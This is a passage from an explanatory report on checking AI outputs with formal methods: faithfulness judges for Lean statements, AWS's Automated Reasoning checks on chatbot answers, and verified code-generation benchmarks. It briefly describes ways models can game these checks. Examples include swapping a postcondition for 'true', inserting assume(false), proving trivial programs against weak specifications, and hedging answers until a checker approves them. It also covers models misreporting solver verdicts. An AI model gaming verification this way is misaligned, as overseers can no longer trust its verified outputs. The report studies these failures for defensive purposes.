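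Venturim and colleagues tested a tool called LeanTrail on 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three papers. A language model decides whether a Lean statement matches the paper, and a separate program without AI checks whether the proof is complete. A mistake by the model can therefore make the tool accept a statement that doesn't match the paper, but not an incomplete proof.

In one case, the paper's theorem required a single constant that works for all sets of numbers, while the Lean version allowed a different constant for each set. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, 17.9% of the results that LeanTrail reported as fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, all of these reports were correct, but GPT-6 Sol recognized only 52.4% of the fully formalized results, compared with 85.7% for Gemini. It rejected the others over differences that the human experts considered harmless,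 such as a rounded number. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these percentages are very rough.

*Beyond LLM Judge* reports the same trade-off on larger collections. Its method combines mechanical checks with two AI reviews. In one, a model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. In the other, one model translates the Lean back into English without seeing the code comments, and a second model compares that translation with the original. A failure in any check or review blocks the statement.

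| Collection | Method | Accepted statements that were unfaithful | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for special functions | GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| | Combined checks | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| | Combined checks | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| | Combined checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |

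The combined checks reduced errors in all three collections, but they also rejected many more faithful statements. The error rates would be lower in a collection with fewer unfaithful statements. In the special-functions collection, for example, 61% of the statements were unfaithful, partly because the researchers deliberately added mistakes.

Suppose that in OpenAI's release the 252 Lean statements of main theorems are all faithful, the other 38 are not, and the checks perform as they did on special functions. GPT-5.5 alone would accept about 208 faithful statements and 4 unfaithful ones. The combined checks would accept about 138 faithful statements and 1 unfaithful one, withholding about 70 more faithful statements to stop 3 more unfaithful ones. That is worthwhile if releasing an unfaithful statement is more than about 23 times as bad as refusing a faithful one. The actual rates could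 be quite different, because a missing main theorem may be easier to notice than a wrong sign, but few research theorems are suitable for numerical tests.

Checkers also need enough context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook theorem about vector spaces whose Lean version covered only complex numbers, although the textbook's author had explained earlier in the book that the results hold for both real and complex numbers. The Lean version had been accepted into one expert-curated collection before other experts noticed the problem.

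Feng and colleagues tested eight models on finding the exact phrases where a Lean statement departed from its source. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements. A filter has an easier task, because one defect is enough to justify a refusal. A more worrying result came when they withheld the surrounding text. In 85 cases, what remained was not enough to decide whether the translation was faithful, and the best model identified only 28.2% of these cases. A filter that gives its checker an isolated theorem will therefore often get a confident verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

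PaperFormalizer lets a paper's author check whether a Lean theorem matches what the text was supposed to mean. It lists each condition of the theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the paper and marks any condition the paper leaves unstated, so the author can confirm the conditions one by one without reading the proof. This check is harder to arrange for OpenAI's 722 papers, because an AI model wrote them and they name only the company as author.

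## Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against company policies

A company's refund policy is better suited to a filter than a research paper is. One formal specification can serve thousands of questions because the same rules apply to all of them, and the company employs people who can decide what an unclear rule means. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that translates a policy document into logical rules once, then uses an SMT solver to test each chatbot answer against them.

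An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, explain how ARc works and report its results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In their main test, ARc's strictest setting wrongly approved 0.6% of all requests but refused 85% of correct answers.

### From a policy document to rules

ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. Each variable has a type, such as number or true/false, and an English description. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. ARc then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one set. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

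An and colleagues illustrate this with the admission policy of a park:

- Regular admission costs $50, and admission in the low season costs 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1, and a pack of five costs $3. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

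Two of the resulting rules look like this:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

Operators come first in this notation. The first rule means that in the low season the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. The second means that twice the number of credits can't exceed the discounted fee, so credits cover at most half of it. ARc's rules can't contain "for every" or "there is", but An and colleagues think most company policies don't need them.

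The company's staff can then vet the rules by reading them in logical notation or in English with a fixed "if … then …" form, correcting them in ordinary language, and trying them out on sample questions. Vetting is optional, and the main test used unvetted rules.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a visitor writes, "I am a senior and want to visit in the low season, and I have $35.40. Can I visit the park?" The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

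Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises, which are the facts it takes for granted, and a conclusion to check:

```
premises:    (and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))
conclusion:  (not isEntryAllowed)
```

The solver compares the three translations by meaning, so differences in notation don't matter. By default, all three must agree. If one model had left out the `not`, ARc would have reported an ambiguous translation and stopped.

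Next, the solver looks for two scenarios that fit both the rules and the premises, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. If it finds only the first kind, the answer follows from the policy and is Valid. If it finds only the second kind, the answer is Invalid. If it finds both, the answer is Satisfiable, meaning it is consistent with the policy but not implied by it. If it finds neither, the premises contradict the rules and the finding is Impossible. ARc has to rule out such contradictions before it approves anything, as Zhou and colleagues had to screen out contradictory assumptions in mathematics.

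The chatbot's answer about the park turns out to be Satisfiable, because the total depends on whether the visitor uses credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor pays for this | $32.50 in cash | $23.125 in cash and $9 for credits |
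| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Using credits raises the fee by $5.625, but each credit saves 40 cents. Ten credits save only $4, and 20 would exceed half the fee, so the visitor can afford to enter only by using exactly 15.

Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong because the visitor can buy the credits. ARc gives a milder verdict because it treats the number of credits as unspecified in the question. A strict filter withholds the answer under either verdict. When An and colleagues put the same question to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both approved the "No" on the assumption that credits couldn't help because they reduce the discount.

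### What happens after the verdict

ARc has three more findings for answers on which the solver reaches no verdict. The table summarizes all seven findings and the advice for developers in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Finding | Meaning | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and premises | Show it to the user |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them | Rewrite it, or block it if that fails |
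| Satisfiable | The answer is right in some cases only | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user about them |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another | Ask the user to clarify, then look for a fault in the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | Split it up, or explain that no check was possible |
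| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | Show it unchecked, or use another kind of filter |

The customer's application handles each finding, because ARc doesn't block anything itself. A strict verified-answer filter would release only Valid answers, but AWS's advice also allows an application to show off-topic answers without any check, and to show the best available answer with a warning when rewriting has failed.

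A Valid finding may cover only part of an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, ARc may approve this. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, but the application has to check that list. AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" as less serious than Valid, so an answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim counts as Valid overall.

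### How many answers get through

An and colleagues based their main test on ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers are right only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect ones. They made 172 of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a condition or changing a yes to a no. The other 14 were for questions that the documents don't answer. ARc checked each of the 563 answers three times because the translations vary from run to run, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

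With three translations that had to agree, ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. An and colleagues summarize this with a measure they call soundness. It has little to do with the soundness of a checker, so per-request soundness is a clearer name:

```
per-request soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all requests = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
precision             = 1 − wrong approvals / approvals    = 1 − 10/179   = 94.4%
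```

Per-request soundness is the probability that a request does not lead to a wrong answer being approved. An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to go wrong. Someone reading an approved answer instead needs to know the precision, which is the share of approved answers that are correct. About 1 in 18 approved answers was wrong.

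The table shows how ARc compares with other methods on the same 1,689 decisions. The first and last rows are there for reference.

| Method | Approved | Wrong | Per-request soundness | Released error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| LINC | 76 (4.5%) | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| ARc, three translations agree | 179 (10.6%) | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
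| ARc, two of three agree | 205 (12.1%) | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 344 (20.4%) | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| AI judge, three verdicts agree | 396 (23.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| AI judge with extended thinking | 671 (39.7%) | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,094 (64.8%) | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% | 86.3% |
| Approve everything | 1,689 (100%) | 558 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 100% |

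A filter that refuses everything gets a perfect score for per-request soundness. A filter that approved 3% of requests at random would also meet the 99% target that An and colleagues set, although a third of its approvals would be wrong. They acknowledge that their measure rewards refusals, so they also report recall.

The AI judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict without using formal logic. With extended thinking, it approved almost four times as many answers as ARc's strictest setting, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of ARc's. That difference could be due to chance, because ARc's rate is based on only 10 errors and every question was counted three times. ARc's lead in per-request soundness comes mostly from approving fewer answers. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors against refusals, ARc's strictest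 setting beats this judge only if an error is more than about 13 times as bad as a refusal. Above about 18 times, refusing everything would be better still.

LINC, an earlier research system, also translates text into logic, but it translates the policy again for every question. It produced no usable translation for 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc, which is a good reason to translate the policy once, in advance. LINC made only one error in 76 approvals, but 76 is too few to show that it is more precise than ARc.

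AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the service's general release, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It doesn't define accuracy, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the later test, in which the service at its strictest setting recognized 14.9% of the correct responses and gave the right verdict on 42.4% of all requests.

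### Why agreement between translations helped so little

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 right ones. This kept 53% of the right approvals and 37% of the wrong ones, which is far less selective than the translation check in the earlier 1,000-query example.

One likely reason is that agreement among the models tests the translation of the answer but not of the policy document. All three models translate the answer into the variables of the same policy, and the solver then applies the same rules. If ARc translated the policy document incorrectly, three faithful translations of the answer will lead to the same wrong approval.

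The extra refusals also account for only a small part of the low recall. With a single translation, ARc already refused 814 of the 1,131 right answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* tells developers who are sure of their rules to look for the cause of an unexpected result in the translation, not in the solver. Often a variable's description is too vague. If a variable for length of service is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may fail to convert "2 years" to 24 months.

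Translating questions into logic can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the text. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five language models answer reasoning questions either directly or by writing constraints for an SMT solver. Using the solver raised accuracy by up to 34.8% on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles close to symbolic logic, but lowered it by up to 44.5% on FOLIO, another set of logic questions. The researchers could predict many of the failures by having a model write the constraints several times and measuring how much the versions varied. Refusing a small share of the questions based on this variation removed 14% to 100% of the errors.

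### The case for low recall

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that companies in regulated industries can do real harm by telling a customer something false, such as that they qualify for an interest-free loan. They count refusals as deferrals rather than failures, because the chatbot can then revise the answer or pass the customer to a member of staff.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that someone has time to handle the deferred requests. In the test, 89% of the requests would have gone to revision or to staff, and 64% of those already had a correct answer. Staff who know this may start to ignore the filter's refusals.

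The test set probably makes ARc's approvals look less reliable than they would be in practice, because a third of the answers in it were wrong and a good chatbot should do better. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, and ARc and the judge approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, 1.3% of the answers released by ARc's strictest setting would be wrong, compared with 1.7% for the judge with extended thinking. ARc would release 14% of all answers and the judge 50%. An error would then have to be more than about 50 times as bad as a refusal for ARc to be the better choice.

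An and colleagues note that they created the test's errors mechanically, by deleting or reversing conditions, and that language models may make different kinds of errors. For example, a chatbot might invent a rule that isn't in the policy. ARc might have no variable for that rule, and would then leave the claim unchecked. The altered test set is also not public, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

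### Revising refused answers

ARc returns an explanation with each refusal. For an Invalid answer, the solver lists the rules that the answer breaks. For a Satisfiable one, it gives a scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. A language model can use this explanation to rewrite the answer. In the park example, "No, unless you buy 15 credits" would pass.

An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. Before any revision, 9% of the answers were Valid. After three rounds, 46% were. How often revision worked within five rounds depended on the original finding:

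| Original finding | Became Valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83% |
| Satisfiable | 69% |
| No translations | 40% |
| Translation ambiguous | 25% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Rewriting the chatbot's answer works well when the problem is in the answer. It does little when the policy model lacks a variable or has two that overlap, and someone has to change the model instead. Rewriting never helped when the premises contradicted the rules, because a new answer changes neither.

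The 46% is based on ARc's own verdicts, and repeated revision gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved, especially as ARc translates each new version afresh. An and colleagues partly tested for this on the ConditionalQA answers. Ten rounds of revision raised the number of approved answers from 55 to 123, and two other automatic judges then assessed the results. Going by the published rates, one judge rejected about 43% of the answers ARc had approved and the other about 26%. Both judges also reject many correct answers, so these figures are not error rates, but a good number of the approved answers could still be wrong.

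ARc did much better than the alternatives on the 14 questions that the documents don't answer, approving a revised answer to only one. Three of the other four methods, which used language models to judge the revisions, approved an answer to all 14. A lenient judge with unlimited revision therefore hardly filters anything. These figures don't measure whether the revised answers were still useful, and a model can get approval by hedging until little is left of the original claim.

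### Vetting the rules

An and colleagues used the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and 62 test cases to measure the effect of vetting. Some cases were sentences from the policy, and the others were questions and answers that people or a language model wrote.

| | Approved | Wrong | Recall | Per-request soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as generated | 13 | 2 | 25.0% | 96.8% |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 45.5% | 100% |

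Several hours of vetting nearly doubled recall and eliminated the wrong approvals, so in this case there was no trade-off between raising recall and avoiding them. But 20 approvals without an error are too few to exclude a true error rate of nearly 14%, by the calculation Bourigault and colleagues used for their certificate. Only about a third of the test cases were new to the people who had revised the rules, so the result looks better than it would on fresh questions.

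The revisions show what goes wrong in translating a policy. Near the beginning, Ryanair's document states that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions follow much later, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. ARc had turned both passages into rules without connecting them:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
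(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
```

For a passenger with a ticket who had to stay behind, the first rule denies the refund and the second grants it. ARc reported the case as Impossible and listed both rules, so the fault was easy to find. The contradiction only caused a refusal, but if ARc had missed the exception entirely, its rules would have been consistent and it could have approved a wrong answer.

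Other problems came from the document itself. It offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. Only the airline, not a translator, can resolve that. Clearer rules would also help filters that don't use logic. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing whether documents comply with an organization's policies, reports that when a language model made the decisions, its accuracy rose from 76.1% with the original policy text to 84.4% with more explicit rules.

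AWS has since made vetting easier. Reviewers can now see which passage each rule came from, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a later update that automates some of the repairs. One tool changes the policy model until it passes the customer's tests, and another rewrites variable descriptions that often lead to ambiguous translations.

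The first tool depends on the quality of the tests. A rule that passes them can still misstate the document, and a test that compares only verdicts can miss a bad translation. If a rule requires more than 12 months of service, a model that converts "2 years" to 20 months will still get the right verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on detecting such errors.

*LEANGUARD* applies the idea to AI agents by checking whether a proposed action, such as issuing a refund, is allowed under a policy that people have reviewed. Agents usually request actions in a fixed format, with fields for details like the customer and the amount, so there is less ordinary language to translate than in a chatbot's answer. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that AWS is also previewing a service for agents, called Greenlight.

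### From the verdict to the reply

In many systems that combine a language model with a solver, the solver returns a verdict and the model puts it into a sentence for the user. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a proof of the verdict doesn't guarantee that this sentence is correct.

Five small open models were given a solver's correct verdicts on logic problems and asked to report the results. Under neutral conditions, four models always reported them correctly, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed the verdict in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text next to the verdict made reversals much more common. Warning the models about such text reduced the reversals but didn't eliminate them. In many of these cases, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the repeated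 verdict would have missed the error.

Huang and Deng recommend taking the model out of this step. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, an ordinary program can compute the reply from the verdict and print it. They didn't test large commercial models, which may well make fewer mistakes, but printing the verdict directly takes almost no resources.

ARc largely avoids the problem because it works in the opposite order, checking the answer after the chatbot has written it. If the application then shows exactly the text that passed, no model can misreport the verdict. The same is true of revised answers, as long as ARc checks the final version.

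The gap returns when the application asks the user for more information. AWS's sample code gives a language model the solver's two scenarios and has it write one to three short questions, but nothing checks those questions. In the park example, the model should ask whether the visitor is willing to buy credits. If it instead asks whether the visitor has any credits, a visitor with none will say no. The translators may then record that the visitor is using no credits, and the solver, given that record, will correctly approve the answer that $35.40 is not enough.

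## Programs generated together with a proof

A company can translate its policy once and then check thousands of answers against it, but each new program usually needs its own specification. Unlike chatbot answers, though, programs are already in a language with exact rules, so ordinary software can turn them into logic, and only the request needs a translator.

An AI model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and the program is released only if a checker accepts the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues call this vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a model works from a description in ordinary language and the resulting program comes with no proof.

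### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

The specification of a function has two parts. The precondition states what the input must satisfy, and the postcondition states what the output must satisfy whenever the input does. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, use the example of finding the largest number in an array. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks roughly like this:

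```
method Largest(nums: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires nums.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length ==> nums[j] <= m
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length && nums[j] == m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < nums.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= nums.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= m
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && nums[j] == m
  {
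    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that m is at least as large as every element and equals one of them.

The array can have any length, so the verifier can't go through the loop pass by pass and relies on the `invariant` lines instead. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first pass and after each one. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. This is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first element, and each pass keeps it true by comparing m with one more element. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the array, so the invariant implies the postcondition. The proof about odd numbers uses the same induction.

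Dafny converts a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, so the model mainly has to supply the invariants and a few hints. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the specification is a separate theorem about the program, and the model has to write a proof that the kernel accepts.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the request is to sort a list of whole numbers, and the specification says only that the output is in order. The following program meets it:

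```
def mySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem ordered (xs : List Int) : (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

Suppose a program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The theorem that its output is always sorted is true and has a one-line proof, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A filter that releases any program with a valid proof of this theorem would release this one.

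Requiring the output to have the same length as the input excludes the empty list, but a program that returns the right number of zeros still passes. The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as before:

```
theorem rearranged (xs : List Int) : (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

Now `mySort` fails for every nonempty list. Together the two conditions determine the output, because a collection of whole numbers has only one increasing order. They don't specify how fast the program must be. If the program sorted records by date, the conditions would also allow records with the same date to appear in any order.

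Published specifications have similar gaps. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) point to a task in an earlier collection that asks for the minimum cost of buying an election, where some voters join for free once enough others have. The formal specification only bounds the cost and requires it to be 0 in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

Preconditions can be wrong too. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing the element at position k from an array, counting from 0, so k must be less than the length. If the precondition requires k to be less than the length minus 1, the proof no longer covers removing the last element, and a program with a bug there can pass. If the precondition allows k to equal the length, the program has to remove an element that doesn't exist, and the filter may refuse every program.

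### Who writes the specification

When people supply the specification and the filter keeps it fixed, a successful proof shows that the program does what they wrote down, and a failed proof means a refusal. When the model also writes the specification, a proof can be worthless. Even without dishonesty, the model can misread the request and make the same mistake in both the program and the specification, so the program can still be proved to meet the specification.

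Even with a fixed specification, the filter has to block shortcuts. Bursuc and colleagues checked whether models had replaced the postcondition with `true` or inserted `assume(false)`, which makes everything after it provable.

### Clover's six comparisons

Clover was an early attempt to filter programs whose specification might also come from a model. It compares the program, its specification and an English description. Dafny checks that the program meets the specification. For the other five comparisons, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and Clover tests whether the reconstruction matches the original. For example, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description alone, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the old one. Clover compares programs by running them on five inputs, and GPT-4 compares the descriptions. Clover accepts an example only if it passes all six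 tests.

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each. The program still satisfied its specification in all 240 faulty versions, so Dafny alone would have accepted them all, while Clover accepted none. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct examples (75%), or 52 (87%) when each comparison had ten chances to pass. The calculation behind Bourigault and colleagues' certificate implies that 0 errors in 240 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, or more if the four versions of a program tend to pass or fail together.

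The extra chances made individual comparisons more lenient. When both the specification and the description were too weak, the comparison based on reconstructing the specification rejected 44 of the 60 faulty examples with one chance and 30 with ten. The other comparisons rejected the rest.

In a trial of the whole process, GPT-4 received only the task descriptions and had 20 attempts at each. It produced a correct program and specification for 41 of the 60 tasks. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 tasks and never accepted a wrong answer, so it covered 65% of the tasks without releasing an error.

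Clover also needs a description precise enough to determine one output for every input. This and other restrictions ruled out 17 of 50 programs that other researchers had written. Clover accepted 24 of the remaining 33, all of them correct. Of the nine it rejected, six contained mistakes, mostly descriptions that contradicted the precondition.

### The 2025 benchmarks

Bursuc and colleagues tested the easier arrangement, in which the specification is given and the model writes the program and the proof. They ran nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task. The success rates are the coverage that a filter would have had:

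| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column is realistic for a filter with a large budget, since an operator can run all nine models and release any program that passes. The tasks differ somewhat between languages. Dafny had the highest rate on all eight sources that the three languages share, and Verus had a higher rate than Lean on six of them. On the tasks taken from VERINA, the nine models together solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean.

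The researchers also inspected a sample of the successes. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that an AI model had mistranslated from another language. Up to a quarter of the released programs might therefore not do what the original task required, although each had a valid proof.

VERINA separately scores how well models write programs, specifications and proofs on its 189 small tasks. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3, the best general model in 2025, wrote a program that passed the tests for 72.6% of the tasks, a good specification for 52.3% and a valid proof for 4.9%. Ye and colleagues counted a specification as good if it was both sound (it admits only correct programs) and complete (it admits every correct program). Feeding Lean's error messages back to a model for up to 64 rounds raised the best proof rate to 20.1%.

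CLEVER is a stricter benchmark. The model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one that people wrote, then write a program and prove that it satisfies the hidden specification. Thakur and colleagues set 161 tasks and allowed 600 seconds for each. No system completed more than one task, which was to add two whole numbers.

### Newer scores

Most of these scores are now badly out of date. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs on an inexpensive open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and uses comparator to confirm that the user's statements are unchanged. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 77 classical algorithms with the same specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. *P³* (2026) tests agents that plan a program and its proof together. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026)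 tests three AI agents on CLEVER.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Earlier coverage | Newer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% (o3, one attempt) | 99.5% (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| VERINA | Program and proof | 15% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 75% (*P³*, Claude Opus 4.7) |
| AlgoVeri | Program and proof | 40% in Dafny (Gemini 3 Flash) | 100% in Lean (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proof | 0.6% | 37% (Sosso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6) |

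At list prices, each AlgoVeri task would have cost the proving service an average of 9 cents, including failed runs. The service proved all but one of the VERINA statements, and it refuted that one, which lacks a necessary precondition. Aristotle had disproved 23 of VERINA's statements, so Ganguly and colleagues presumably worked with a corrected version.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools now solve 93 to 100 of the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks on which Aristotle solved 69. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in a benchmark of Rust programs, at about a dollar each. The second paper does not establish how much of this success carries over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

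### Errors in the reference specifications

The low score on CLEVER has little to do with proofs. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161 hidden specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. People had written the specifications by hand and reviewed one another's work.

In 21 of the flawed specifications, the author had misinterpreted the English description. In 48, the author had made a mistake in writing the Lean, and the most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". In a specification for the largest element of a list, this mistake would turn "if the list is nonempty, the output is its largest element" into "the list is nonempty and the output is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version for an empty list, so a filter would reject every program. For 13 other tasks, the reference specification was correct, but the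 agents chose a different reading that the English description also allowed.

Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 proved a program correct for 104 of the 161 tasks, but 34 of those proofs used a flawed specification. A filter that trusted the reference specifications would have had 65% coverage, and up to 33% of the programs it released would have been wrong. Specifications supplied by people are therefore not necessarily faithful.

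CLEVER's equivalence test also has a loophole. It checks whether the same programs satisfy both specifications, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude passed the test this way on two flawed tasks.

When Claude wrote its own specifications, it produced a valid specification, a program and a proof for 151 tasks (94%). The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, but the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable. The tasks are short functions whose descriptions have been public since 2021, so results could be much worse for less familiar or less clear requests.

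### When the request is ambiguous

Shashank (2026) deliberately used unclear requests in *FCP* (Formal Context Protocol), which separates conformance from fidelity. Conformance is whether a program satisfies a formal reading of the request, which a solver can often decide. Fidelity is whether that reading is faithful to the request. No algorithm can decide fidelity, but one example can show that a reading is wrong.

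FCP therefore has two AI models formalize the request without seeing the program or each other's work. A solver looks for cases that one formalization allows and the other forbids, and FCP presents any such case to the person who made the request. FCP also searches for requirements that contradict each other, outputs that the request leaves open, and rules whose conditions can never be met.

In one test, a store's checkout function must follow seven rules. Two of them are that shipping is free from $50 and that adding items must never lower the amount charged. No program can follow both, because a cart of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart of $50.00 costs $50.00. Three Claude models detected the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests and a program that passed them, but every program broke one of the rules. FCP found the two conflicting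 carts before any code was written and prompted for a choice of which rule to relax.

Shashank's fullest measurement of the trade-off between coverage and errors used four hardware designs. AI models formalized the requirements, and only 45% of their formal versions were equivalent to the intended meaning. The table compares rules for certifying a requirement, using 104 readings of requirements on correct designs and 244 cases in which a design violated the requirement.

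| Rule for certifying a requirement | Certified on correct designs | Certified despite a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One model's version has a proof | 88% | 23% |
| Both models' versions have proofs | 74% | 4% |
| Both have proofs, and they agree given the other requirements | 30% | 0% |
| Both have proofs, and they agree in every situation | 7% | 0% |

If one requirement in ten were violated, the first rule would certify 82% of all requirements, and 2.8% of those certifications would be wrong. The second would certify 67%, with 0.6% wrong. The third would certify 27% and, going by these results, make no errors. The third rule would be better than the second only if an error were about 100 times as bad as a refusal, although each refusal here is a question that the person who made the request can answer.

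The ten programming tasks each contained one planted contradiction. FCP issued 90 certificates that a program met a requirement, and 3 were wrong. All three concerned a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for large deposits. Under a literal reading, the program has to accept a deposit of $495.01, and the bonus then takes the balance over the limit. Both formalizing models and all three programming models counted the bonus toward the limit and rejected the deposit. This shared misreading removed the contradiction, so the certificates were wrong even though the proofs were valid.

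Agreement between models was weak evidence elsewhere too. In nine of the ten tasks, all three programs resolved the contradiction the same way. Matching translations in Amazon's ARc had the same weakness. Shashank's remedy is to have another model deliberately adopt the reading that no other model used. In its final form, the remedy removed the 3 wrong certificates and kept 84 of the 87 right ones, but he designed it after seeing the failure.

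For short requests, a simpler method did better than FCP. FCP reviewed 53 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete versions of standard programming problems and raised a solver-backed question about 34 of them. The same model without tools, told only to ask before coding, raised a question for about 56 of 60 flawed versions and for 1 of the 20 clear originals.

### Tests as a release rule

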